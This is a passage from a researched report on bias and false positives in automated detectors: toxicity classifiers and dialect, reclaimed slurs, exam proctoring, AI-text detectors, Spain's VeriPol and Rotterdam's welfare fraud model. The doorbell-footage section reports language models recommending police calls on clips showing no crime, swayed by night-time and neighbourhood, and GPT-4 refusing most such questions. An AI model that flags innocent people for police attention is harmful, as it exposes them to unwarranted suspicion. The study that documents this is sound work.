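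Detectors might also start flagging a wider range of conduct as violations become rare, even without any influence from annotators. Albrecht and Spektor tested this in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, a 2025 conference paper, using a small neural network that learns from sequences. After one category became rare, the network identified only 61% of its members, although 99% of the items it placed there were correct. It had become more inclined to choose the common category, as models trained to minimise errors tend to do. Larger models might behave differently, but in this experiment rarity alone did not reproduce the human tendency to broaden a category as it becomes rare.

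### Language models as annotators

Several recent studies compare language models' labels with people's. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), two Anthropic models, Haiku and Sonnet, flagged 22% and 27% of web comments as toxic, compared with 7.6% in the human labels. The researchers then adjusted each language model's threshold so that it flagged as many comments as were toxic in the human labels, but every model still over-flagged comments that addressed somebody directly. Among comments that people had judged non-toxic, the models were 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag one that used words like "you" at least four times as one that never used them.

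This looks like drift in the strict sense, because saying "you" breaks no rule but often accompanies an insult. The ratio may overstate the effect of the word itself, since comments aimed at a person may be ruder on average even when most raters don't flag them. Detoxify, an older kind of toxicity classifier, had a ratio of 3.2, so the problem is not limited to language models.

Instructions affect what models flag, as they do with people. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models that read both text and images on increasingly detailed versions of a moderation policy. With only a short description of each label, the models flagged far more than human annotators did. Detailed rules lowered every model's flagging rate on randomly chosen posts, bringing it closer to the human rate, although similar rates don't show that models and humans flagged the same posts. Explaining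 the reasons for a policy reduced flagging less reliably, and increased it for a few models.

A model given the exact rule is not necessarily harsher than people. *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian-language test based on professional codes of ethics, gave the model acting as judge the clause at issue. On benign items, the model found a violation 12.3% of the time, compared with 13.6% in the human labels, a difference small enough to be chance. The human figure rises to 18.9% if a majority vote of three annotators replaces the adjudicator's decision. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that language models' verdicts depended on both a rule's wording and its purpose, as people's do. Changing the prompt and the rating scale shifted the verdicts but did not remove this pattern.

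### Paid annotators, low stakes and invented rules

Balagopalan and colleagues picked items in which at least one banned feature was arguably present. This makes a difference between the two questions easier to detect, but the average gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary stream of photos or comments, which would contain more obvious cases. The codes were also short, and the researchers deliberately left out anything that required specialist knowledge or a judgement about intent, whereas identifying benefit fraud requires both.

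These labels had no real consequences, such as someone losing a home or a meal. If people are lenient because they fear harming someone, higher stakes should make them more lenient and widen the gap between facts and verdicts. But investigators whose managers count detected fraud have reason to be stricter, as do moderators who get into trouble only for violations they miss. Neither the Mechanical Turk workers nor the Harvard students judging imaginary proposals faced these pressures. The team told Zewe it wanted to repeat the study with experts such as doctors and lawyers.

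## Tests of content moderation: dialect, reclaimed words and identity terms

Outsiders can test a moderation classifier by taking speech that the rules permit, changing its dialect or a single word, and comparing the scores. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that the toxicity scorer Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", a harmless way to say the same thing in African American English, 95%.

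Matched sentences like these hold the meaning fixed, but they are written for the test, and people may not talk that way. Real posts avoid this problem but differ in content as well as dialect. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English through an open toxicity model. The average score was 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the others. Ghimire counted every flag as a false positive but conceded that some of the tweets could be toxic. Differences in content could therefore explain part of the gap.

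### The first tests

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes work at Jigsaw, a Google unit, on a classifier for comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. In the training data, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About a tenth of the comments in the researchers' test sample were toxic, so these figures imply that more than half of the comments containing the word were toxic. The classifier could therefore have learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity even if the labels were correct.

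To measure the problem, the team put identity terms into templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]", which produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They then retrained the classifier with 4,620 extra Wikipedia passages that used the affected terms harmlessly. Its AUC on the template sentences rose from 0.952 to 0.960 and hardly changed on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages instead lowered the template score to 0.946, so the improvement came from the harmless uses of the terms rather than from having more data.

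To study dialect, Sap and colleagues trained one classifier on about 25,000 tweets labelled by crowdworkers. Among tweets not labelled offensive, the classifier flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in what the researchers call White-aligned English. It missed more of the offensive tweets in White-aligned English, 7.9% compared with 1.1% in African American English.

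These tweets were unusual, because their collectors had started from a list of 1,000 hate-speech terms and the crowdworkers had labelled 77% of the results offensive. But the gap also appeared in a much larger collection of tweets, where the classifier was about twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Among users who had reported their own race, the ratio was about 1.5. Both comparisons assume that neither group's average tweet is more toxic, which Sap and colleagues state but do not test. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found racial bias with all five, so the problem was not limited to one set of labels.

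Part of the gap came from the annotators. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of answers were "yes" when workers saw only the text. The figure fell to 33.1% when they also learned the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. Changing the instructions changed the labels for the same tweets, as with the factual and normative questions about dogs and dress codes. The experiment doesn't establish which labels were right. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

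### One prompt in six kinds of English

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested filters that block requests to image generators for harmful pictures. They took 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful picture descriptions in standard American English and had a language model rewrite each in five dialects. They ran every version through three filters: NSFW-T, a small open classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each filter flagged.

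| English | NSFW-T, harmless | NSFW-T, harmful | LatentGuard, harmless | LatentGuard, harmful | OpenAI, harmless | OpenAI, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6 | 71.6 | 3.8 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 30.0 |
| African American | 32.4 | 88.1 | 8.1 | 52.4 | 0.1 | 26.9 |
| Chicano | 43.8 | 76.1 | 2.8 | 45.2 | 0.2 | 28.2 |
| Singaporean | 21.3 | 74.1 | 8.6 | 41.9 | 0.3 | 28.5 |
| Indian | 15.7 | 69.4 | 1.3 | 34.6 | 0.2 | 29.8 |
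| Jamaican | 8.0 | 73.2 | 6.5 | 41.7 | 0.2 | 25.4 |

NSFW-T's false positive rate doubled in African American English, from 15.58% to 32.37%, and almost tripled in Chicano English, to 43.75%. Its score for a description of an unmade bed with a laptop on it rose from 0.07 to 0.69 when the model rewrote the description in African American English. But the false positive rate did not change in Indian English, and it roughly halved in Jamaican English. OpenAI's service almost never flagged a harmless prompt in any variety, but it caught fewer harmful prompts in every English dialect except Indian English, where the change was negligible. It also caught fewer in Bavarian than in standard German (24% against 32%), and slightly fewer in Egyptian than in standard Arabic.

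To test whether the filters were reacting to unfamiliar text in general, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until a separate model rated them as far from the originals as the dialect versions were. NSFW-T's false positive rate moved by less than half a percentage point, so unfamiliarity cannot explain its response to Chicano or African American English. Typos alone raised LatentGuard's false positive rate by 2.5 to 5.2 points, and this effect accounts for about 3 points of its 4.3-point rise in African American English.

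The rewritten prompts may also have differed in meaning from the originals. No native speakers wrote or checked them, and some contain new vocabulary as well as new grammar. The unmade bed became "all messed up", and a skateboarder's jump became a "sick" trick. The harmless rewrites in Chicano English, which had the largest penalty, were also the least similar to their originals. Their average similarity was 0.61, compared with 0.56 between two different harmless prompts from the same category. The researchers had another model translate everything back into standard English and found negligible changes in toxicity and meaning. This is somewhat reassuring, although translating back could also remove a misleading word like "sick".

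Some safety systems alter the image instead of blocking the prompt. One, PromptGuard, appeared to spoil about 20% of harmless images requested in standard English and 40% to 50% of those requested in each of the five dialects, including Indian English. The measure is crude because it counts any large mismatch between image and request, whatever the cause. By the same measure, Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the image as it forms, spoiled under 1% in every variety of English.

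### Over-policing of style, or unreliability?

"Over-policing of style" fairly describes how NSFW-T treats African American and Chicano English. The phrase doesn't fit NSFW-T's treatment of Jamaican English, or OpenAI's service, which instead gives dialect speakers weaker protection.

The filters NSFW-T and LatentGuard both separate harmful from harmless prompts better in some dialects than in standard English, so "unreliable outside standard English" does not describe all the results. One measure of this separation is the likelihood ratio, the flag rate for harmful prompts divided by the rate for harmless ones. NSFW-T's ratio is 4.6 in standard English, 2.7 in African American English and 1.7 in Chicano English, but 9.1 in Jamaican English. LatentGuard's is 9.8 in standard English, about 16 in Chicano English and about 27 in Indian English.

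The evidence supports the narrower claim that each filter responds to particular features of particular dialects, and that only testing can show whether a feature raises or lowers the score. Averaging results across dialects or filters would hide most of these differences. The errors still aren't random for individual speakers, because someone whose ordinary way of writing raises the score will encounter them repeatedly.

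The training data are a likely cause. Kim and colleagues trained a filter of NSFW-T's type on standard English alone. Its false positive rates in the dialects differed from the standard rate by 11.5 points on average, though the difference varied a lot between training runs. When 1% of the training prompts were in dialect, the gap shrank to about 0.1 points. This result may overstate how easy the problem is to fix, because the retrained filters were almost perfectly accurate, far better than the real ones. That may be because the harmless and harmful prompts came from two different collections that were easy to tell apart.

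### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the targeted group use among themselves to express affection or pride. The same word can be abusive in one post and friendly in another. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested whether models can tell the difference, using 300 posts that each contained a racist, homophobic or misogynist slur. At least five people from the affected community had labelled each post, and they judged about 59% to be reclaimed uses.

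The audit covered four models built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3), four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and Perspective, which its owner is retiring. Chance and Chang measured agreement with the community's majority label using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Across all the posts, the models' scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the racist slur, almost every model scored below zero, and the best reached 0.04. Labeling every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only when the prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

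WildGuard flagged every post with a reclaimed slur as harmful, and it also flagged nearly every derogatory post. The audit included no posts without slurs, so it can't show whether the model treats reclaimed slurs worse than other harmless speech. WildGuard was designed to classify conversations with chatbots, not freestanding social media posts, and the result is a good reason not to use it to moderate social media posts.

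Whether these flags are drift depends on the policy. Llama Guard 3's policy bans content that demeans or dehumanises people for characteristics such as race. Friendly use of a slur within the group it targets does neither, but the model still flagged posts with reclaimed uses of the racist and homophobic slurs at high rates. ShieldGemma's policy explicitly names racial slurs, so its flags may correctly enforce a strict rule.

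The task is also harder than it appears from the low scores, because the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, which often can't be determined from the text of a post. Most of the models are about two years old, so current ones may do better.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites similar results for four older models on HateCheck, a public set of test sentences. The models correctly cleared only about 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs, but almost all harmless swearing.

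Adding definitions to the prompt brought GPT-4o and Gemma 2 closer to the community's labels but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. When ShieldGemma received an extra sentence saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang interpret this as a general lowering of scores that risks missing real abuse, although the larger fall for reclaimed posts suggests that the model also got slightly better at telling the two kinds apart.

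The problem extends to words that were never slurs. For *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 harmless sentences containing queer slang from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles, and had 33 volunteers check a sample. Two older toxicity classifiers flagged 7.8% and 31.2% of the sentences. The study had no matching set of ordinary sentences, so these rates alone don't prove that the classifiers penalize slang. However, some examples with drag slang such as "throw shade", which has Black and Latine roots, scored as high as examples with reclaimed slurs.

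### From test sets to live platforms

There is much less evidence about what platforms remove. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, who ran a widely used toxicity scorer on the tweets of prominent US drag queens. A significant number of these accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults as a way of coping with hostility, and the scorer could not recognise this. The researchers scored the tweets themselves, so the study shows what the scorer would have flagged, not what Twitter took down.

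The evidence from live platforms that Sabadin and colleagues cite is mostly about failures to act on harmful posts rather than wrongful removals. In 2023, for instance, Amnesty International reported that Meta's moderation systems had failed to respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. To measure wrongful removals, a researcher would need a random sample of posts, the platform's decision on each (which only the platform can supply), and an independent judgement of whether each post broke the rules.

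The harm from inflated scores would depend on how the platform used them. Dixon and colleagues imagine a classifier that scores every comment containing "gay" too highly. If a website deletes high-scoring comments, the subject becomes harder to discuss there. If staff review all comments before publication and start with the highest scores, the same comments may appear sooner than others.

### Words or behaviour

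Sabadin and colleagues argue that moderation systems both flag harmless messages and miss harmful ones because they judge messages by vocabulary and surface form, when harm lies in what a message does. A system may flag friendly talk in a dialect because it shares vocabulary with abuse, and miss an adult grooming a child because the adult uses only praise, small talk and requests for secrecy. Their example is the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is alarming from an unknown adult but harmless from an older sibling planning a surprise. A system that reads only the words could not tell the two apart.

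One study tested five open systems on two kinds of HateCheck sentence in eleven languages. Some were harmless but resembled hate, such as a post quoting a hateful remark to condemn it. Others were hateful but contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. In English, a simple word list flagged 53% of the harmless sentences and missed 61% of the hateful ones. PolyGuard, a model trained for moderation, flagged 61% of the harmless sentences and missed under 1% of the hateful ones. The most balanced system, the larger of two Qwen3Guard models, flagged 26% and missed 9%. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system was reliably worse than individual native speakers at telling the two kinds apart.

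The results also show why a test should count both false positives and missed hate speech. The larger Qwen3Guard model flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi, written in Latin script, than in any other language, but it also missed 77% of the hateful ones, a higher share than in any other language. An auditor who counted only false positives would have concluded that the model treated Hindi speakers best.

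These results are good evidence that current systems make both errors, but weaker evidence for the proposed cause. A system can do worse than native speakers for reasons other than relying on vocabulary, and the three guard models were designed to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether a system that looks for harmful behaviour would do better, because suitable test sets for grooming, coercion and scams don't exist. All three authors declare ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops such systems.

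HateCheck's results on swearing suggest that some of the wrongful flags have a simpler cause, a shortage of harmless examples in the training data. Models probably learned that swearing can be harmless because their training data included many harmless uses of it, but few friendly uses of slurs. If so, adding harmless examples, as Dixon and colleagues did, might fix much of the problem without a new theory of harm. The behavioural argument is stronger for grooming, where a harmful message can be identical to a harmless one and more examples can't separate them. But judging behaviour means reading whole conversations, which exposes more private speech to analysis.

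### Written exceptions learned from past errors

Another remedy is to give the model better instructions without changing the model itself. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, start with a common setup in which a language model receives a platform's written policy and applies it to each post. They keep the policy fixed and add a "decision playbook" of 10 or 11 short rules. A stronger model writes these rules based on the first model's mistakes on a few hundred labelled examples.

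Within each section of the policy, the model checks exceptions before rules that define violations, and every rule states when it does not apply. One exception covers reclaimed words used in friendly talk within a group, unless the post is hostile to a group. The model must cite the rule behind each decision, so the procedure can count how many errors each rule corrects and how many it introduces, then revise or delete the bad rules.

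In a test on 500 social media posts, the playbook raised accuracy from 60.2% to 68.6%, correcting 79 errors and introducing 37 new ones. Among 137 posts that mentioned one of eight groups but were not hate speech, the share wrongly labelled as hate speech fell from 40.88% to 16.79%. The same playbook helped two other models that were not used to write it. On a test about unfair terms in consumer contracts, the share of lawful clauses wrongly flagged fell from 19% to 10%.

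On another set of posts, overall accuracy improved from 73% to 80%, but the false positive rate for groups rose from 7.41% to 18.52%. This rate is based on only 27 posts, so the increase was from two wrongly labelled posts to five. An increase still makes sense, because the model had mostly missed violations in this dataset when given the policy alone, so the procedure wrote more rules for catching them. The procedure also applied no penalty to a playbook unless the rate for groups rose by more than 10 percentage points, which allowed some increase in false positives in exchange for better accuracy.

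The headline improvement is also an imperfect measure of reduced drift. The policy had a lesser category, "offensive", between hate speech and normal speech. In the training data, every rule credited with correcting a false hate speech label on a post about one of the groups did so by changing the label to "offensive". Many of these posts were therefore still violations, and the playbook had corrected only their severity. The two models that reused the playbook provide better evidence. Their wrongful flags on entirely normal posts about the groups fell by 10 to 15 percentage points.

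A playbook also depends on the labels used to produce it. If annotators labelled a dialect offensive, the procedure could turn their judgement into a written rule. A reviewer could at least read that rule and delete it. But the rules a model cites may not be the ones that determine its decisions, so the reviewer would still need to check that deleting the rule changes what the model flags.

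## Tests of detectors that read demeanour, behaviour or writing style

A moderation classifier reads the message that may break the rule, but some detectors lack such direct evidence and score a person's manner instead. Exam software seldom captures hidden notes, so it scores behaviour such as where a student looks. A program that checks robbery reports for lies has no record of the robbery itself, so it scores how the report is worded.

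Demeanour, behaviour and writing style are weak evidence of rule-breaking when people who follow the rules show the same signs almost as often. Suppose 30% of students who cheat keep looking away from the screen, and so do 20% of those who don't, because they are anxious, have a tic or look away to think. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5. If 5% of students cheat, about 7% of those flagged for looking away are cheating. A better camera would record the looking away more accurately, but that would not make it stronger evidence of cheating. Disability, culture and writing in a second language can also produce the behaviour or writing style that a detector flags, and these causes are more common in some groups than in others.

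### Faces missing from the frame

Exam rules typically forbid notes and outside help. Respondus Monitor, which at least 1,500 US universities use, films students through their webcams and flags events such as a missing face, a different person in the frame or a lost internet connection. It then rates each recording as low, medium or high priority for the instructor to review. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes and colleagues, 2022) examined Respondus Monitor's reports on 357 students in four courses at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020.

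| Skin tone | Students | Flags per exam | "Missing from frame" flags per exam | Exam time flagged | Time with face detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker | 41 | 6.07 | 4.79 | 7.6% | 78% |
| Medium | 187 | 1.91 | 1.39 | 3.3% | 87% |
| Lighter | 129 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 1.6% | 92% |

Men and women did not differ significantly in flags overall, but the 24 women with darker skin were 5.6 times as likely to be flagged as women with lighter skin.

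"Missing from frame" flags account for about four-fifths of the gap between the darkest and lightest groups. The software seems to have had two faults. It detected darker faces less reliably, and it counted a missing face as a sign of cheating, although many students rest their heads on their hands. Training on more varied faces could fix the first fault but not the second.

The researchers watched 298 of the recordings to see whether behaviour explained the gap. A similar share of students in each group hid their faces or left the frame at least once, but the researchers did not record how many times each student did so. Students with darker and medium skin were slightly more likely to be lit from behind or the side, which may have contributed to the gap.

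The reviewers saw possible cheating in 12 recordings. Eight of these had a low priority score, so an instructor who skipped low-scoring recordings would have missed them. Low scores were less common in this group than among all students (82%), so the score may have been slightly informative, but 12 cases are too few to tell. Nobody confirmed that these students had cheated, and the reviewers themselves counted repeatedly looking off camera as a sign of possible cheating.

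The study covered one version of one product and did not compare students by disability. A student whose condition causes frequent movement could plausibly set off the same flags, but the study did not measure how often that happens.

### Writing that resembles a machine's

Many schools forbid students to hand in AI-written text as their own. Some detectors of such text measure perplexity, which is roughly how poorly a language model predicts each next word. Generated text tends to be predictable, but so does the writing of people with a limited vocabulary.

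*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) revisits the best-known test, which Liang and colleagues published in 2023. They ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1% of the Americans'.

The groups differed in age and topic as well as native language, but Liang's team also tested the effect of word choice by altering the essays. Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), reports that false alarms fell significantly when the team had ChatGPT make the Chinese students' word choices sound more native, and rose when the Americans' word choices were simplified. The detectors were therefore responding to vocabulary. Cheats could use similar edits to avoid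 detection. When ChatGPT rewrote its own admission essays in more literary language at the team's request, the highest detection rate fell from 100% to 13%.

Al Ali and colleagues ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same two sets of essays. It flagged none of the Americans' essays and 23.1% of the Chinese students', down from 48% for the best of the 2023 detectors. But other researchers can obtain these essays, so developers may have trained on them, and the improvement on new essays could be smaller. Plagramme's scores were almost unrelated to perplexity, so something else must explain the remaining gap between the two groups.

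The researchers found no consistent gap between native and non-native writers in Czech. Plagramme flagged 2% of a sample of essays by non-native speakers and 1% of essays by native schoolchildren. Two detectors that the team trained did not consistently favour either group. Czech essays by non-native speakers were less predictable than those by native speakers. A limited vocabulary makes writing more predictable, while grammatical mistakes make it less so. The researchers suggest that mistakes matter more in Czech because its word forms are so complex.

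One of their own detectors at first did much better on the native children's essays, correctly clearing 71.6%. The team traced this to the non-breaking space, an invisible character that appeared only in those essays. After they replaced it with ordinary spaces, the detector cleared only 42.4%. They suspect the detector had learned to associate rare characters with human writers, a shortcut like the hospital token in the X-rays. Their simpler detector flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, while Plagramme flagged 4%.

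In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared 135,389 documents by non-native English writers, mostly academic papers and application essays, with versions corrected by a professional editor. The author and content stayed the same, so a change in score had to come from the wording. Of the 13 detectors they tested, four flagged more than 99% of the unedited documents from before ChatGPT, and four flagged fewer than 1%.

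These extremes are hard to interpret. The team used the same threshold for every detector instead of tuning each one, which may partly explain the rates near 100%. They also included no AI-written text, so a detector that never flagged anything would have received a perfect score.

Editing lowered the false positive rate of the detector MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised that of Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6%. The paper's tables give different sizes for these changes but agree on their direction. The same corrections could therefore stop one detector from flagging an author's text and cause another to flag it. Editing made almost no difference for several other detectors. One of the three researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the documents.

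Autistic writers have also reported false accusations. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested whether a detector flags autistic people's writing more often. They ran 33,216 Reddit posts, each cut to 300 words, through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.7% of posts from autism forums and 1.2% of posts from general forums. The autism posts were not more predictable than the others, so perplexity doesn't explain the difference. Nobody verified the writers' diagnoses, and the forums covered different topics. The study did not test current detectors, so it is weak evidence about them.

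### A lie detector for robbery reports

Falsely reporting a robbery is a crime in Spain. In 2018, the Spanish National Police introduced VeriPol, which estimated from the wording of a report whether the complainant had made it up.

*Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports* (Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues, 2018) describes how the detector was built using 1,122 robbery reports from 2015, 588 labelled "false" and 534 labelled "true". One experienced officer reviewed and labelled the reports over two years, and the team discarded many others whose status was uncertain, so the model learned one officer's judgement of the clearer cases.

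VeriPol scored each report by adding up weights for words and grammatical features. Other things being equal, the word "lawyer" multiplied the estimated odds of a false report by about 1.5. "Insurance", "iPhone", "helmet" and "barely" also raised the score, as did negations and short reports. "Doctor", "neighbour", "beard" and "bus" lowered it. The researchers' explanation is that liars give few details and tend to describe an attacker they could not see. But a real victim attacked from behind by a robber in a helmet would also have few details to give, and many honest people insure their phones.

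In *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector*, officers told AlgorithmWatch that they write down what they have understood in their own words rather than the complainant's, and that part of their VeriPol training was learning to write in a way the software could process. A score could therefore depend on which officer took the complaint.

In tests on reports held out one at a time, VeriPol agreed with the label 91.5% of the time. It caught 545 of the 588 false reports and wrongly flagged 52 of the 534 true ones. Its usefulness depends on what share of all reports are false, which nobody knows. Police had proved only 3.98% of Spain's 2015 robbery reports false, but most cases remained unsolved. The researchers suggested about 57%, based on the police department that had exposed the largest share. At the error rates in these tests, 93% of flags would be correct if 57% of reports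 were false, but only 28% if 3.98% were false.

Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues report that in a June 2017 pilot in Murcia and Málaga, about 84% of the complainants whom officers questioned after a high score confessed, and police closed far more false-report cases than in a normal June. But the pilot had no comparison group. Specialists in false reports supervised it, and officers also worked through the year's open cases, so part of the increase probably came from the extra effort. A confession is better evidence than a score, but the two are not fully independent when officers question someone because the software flagged them.

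Police ran 49,702 complaints through VeriPol in 2019 but only 3,762 in 2022, according to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025). They abandoned it in October 2024, and the interior ministry said this was because VeriPol's results were not valid in court. A few weeks earlier, *Three predictive policing approaches in Spain* (Martínez Garay, Boix Palop and colleagues, 2024) had criticised the 57% assumption, the small training sample and the lack of a protocol for using the tool. A human rights organisation commissioned and helped fund that report. The ministry did not cite these criticisms, so it is unclear whether they influenced the decision.

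### Doorbell footage and the decision to call the police

General-purpose AI models can also act as detectors when asked to judge footage. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) used 928 clips from Amazon Ring home cameras that residents had shared online. Human annotators labelled what happened in each clip, and 39% showed a theft or an attempted break-in. The researchers gave frames from each clip to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet and asked whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether someone should call the police.

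Gemini never identified a crime, GPT-4 did in under 1% of its responses and Claude did in 12%. Yet for clips in which annotators saw no crime, GPT-4 recommended calling the police 12% of the time (excluding the four-fifths of cases in which it refused to answer), Gemini 39% and Claude 43%. In one clip of a visitor waiting at a door, GPT-4 described someone "checking or reading some papers" when asked about a crime, but someone looking through what might be another person's mail when asked about the police.

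These models were harsher when asked what to do than when asked for facts, whereas people judging dogs and dress codes were more lenient when asked for a verdict. Not every recommendation to call the police is a mistake, since a resident might reasonably call about a stranger trying to look through windows before any crime has occurred. The factors that influenced the recommendations are stronger evidence of drift. With the type of activity and other recorded factors held constant, night-time raised the chance of a recommendation by 33 to 48 percentage points. Gemini's recommendations rose about as much for people who came to the door and left at once as for thieves.

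The neighbourhood results are mixed. Nobody told the models where a clip came from, but after the same adjustments GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in areas with more white residents. The unadjusted rates don't show this pattern clearly. For clips without a crime, no model's rate differed significantly between majority-white and other areas. For clips with a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police more often in majority-white areas (65% against 52%). Outside majority-white areas, Claude recommended calling the police for about 45% of clips, whether or not they showed a crime. Darker skin did not make any of the models significantly more likely to recommend calling the police.

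All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently. The 2026 survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* reprints the example of the visitor at the door but does not repeat the experiment.

### When a person checks the flag

Defenders of these systems reply that a flag only prompts a human to look more closely. A ministry source told AlgorithmWatch that VeriPol was a complementary tool and that police recorded a complaint as false only after the complainant admitted it. Respondus Monitor leaves the decision to the instructor. If reviewers reliably clear innocent people, a detector with many false alarms may do little harm.

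Whether a reviewer can catch a false flag depends on whether they have better evidence than the detector. A proctoring flag points to a moment in a recording, where an instructor can see that the student's face was there all along. A flag for AI-written text usually comes with nothing similar to check. Plagiarism software can show the copied source, but, as Chambers and Kelley point out, an AI-text detector gives only a prediction and a score. A teacher would need other evidence, such as drafts or a conversation with the student about the work.

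Officers who reread the same text may misjudge more true reports than the detector does. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues asked two expert officers to judge 659 of the robbery reports from their wording alone. One officer called 37% of the true reports false and the other 61%, while VeriPol did so for 11%. The comparison favours VeriPol somewhat, because the same officer's labels were used to train it and to define the right answers. Still, an officer who disbelieves most true reports is unlikely to correct a false alarm without investigating further.

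There is little evidence on what reviewers do. At Louisville, proctoring reports were never the main basis for a formal cheating case and served as supporting evidence in only three. But instructors told Yoder-Himes and colleagues that they often rely on such reports to identify cheating and rarely take those cases to a committee, so the cases would not appear in official records. The researchers did not track what happened to the flagged students. Some of the harm also comes before any review. If an instructor turns on face alerts, the software interrupts students during the exam whenever it fails to detect their faces.

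The VeriPol figures are also unclear. The ministry source said that VeriPol flagged about one complaint in 20, and in 2019 police classified 4.7% of the complaints it had processed as false. No published data show whether these similar shares refer to the same complaints. In testing, VeriPol flagged nearly 10% of true reports, so an overall flag rate of about 5% is surprisingly low. Police must have used a stricter threshold, or the software behaved differently on live complaints.

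### The EU's ban on inferring emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines distinguish between observing behaviour and inferring emotion from it. For example, a system may note that a job candidate is smiling but may not conclude that the candidate is happy (Technology's Legal Edge, *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace*, 2025). The ban covers inferences from posture and typing patterns but not from written text.

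It would therefore apply to exam software that labelled a student nervous. It probably would not apply to software that reports a missing face, or to an AI-text detector, which infers authorship, not emotion, from writing. A system that scored an averted gaze as "suspicious" without naming an emotion might also fall outside it.

The ban applies only in work and education, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. A different part of the Act covers police lie detectors. Civio notes that the Act classes polygraphs as high-risk, which means stricter requirements for review and transparency but not a ban.

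## Inside a deployed model: Rotterdam's welfare fraud scores

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a fraud detector to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Journalists later obtained the model file, its code and the training data, which let them run the detector themselves, something outsiders rarely get to do. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities the journalists contacted, only Rotterdam would share its code.

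The city released the training data by accident. Citing privacy, it sent charts of how each input was distributed instead of the data, but the file that generated the charts also contained the underlying records, as Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* explains. The records covered 12,707 people the city had investigated, but did not include their names or what each investigation had found.

### How the model ranked people

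The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018 and rebuilt the model every year with the latest results. The journalists tested the version in use in 2020 and 2021. It is a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees, in this case 500. Each tree applies up to nine yes-or-no tests to a person, such as whether the person is a woman, and the results determine a number. Training fits each tree after the first to the errors left by the trees before it. The model adds up the 500 numbers and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

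Later questions in a tree depend on earlier answers. A woman might face questions about her children and a man questions about his language skills, so the same fact can raise one person's score and lower another's. Running the model is therefore the only practical way to find out how an input affects a score.

The city ranked recipients by score, and the top tenth, about 3,000 people, were candidates for investigation. It typically called in 1,000 to 1,500 of them a year, skipping those it had checked recently. These people made up as much as a third of everyone it investigated.

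### What went into a score

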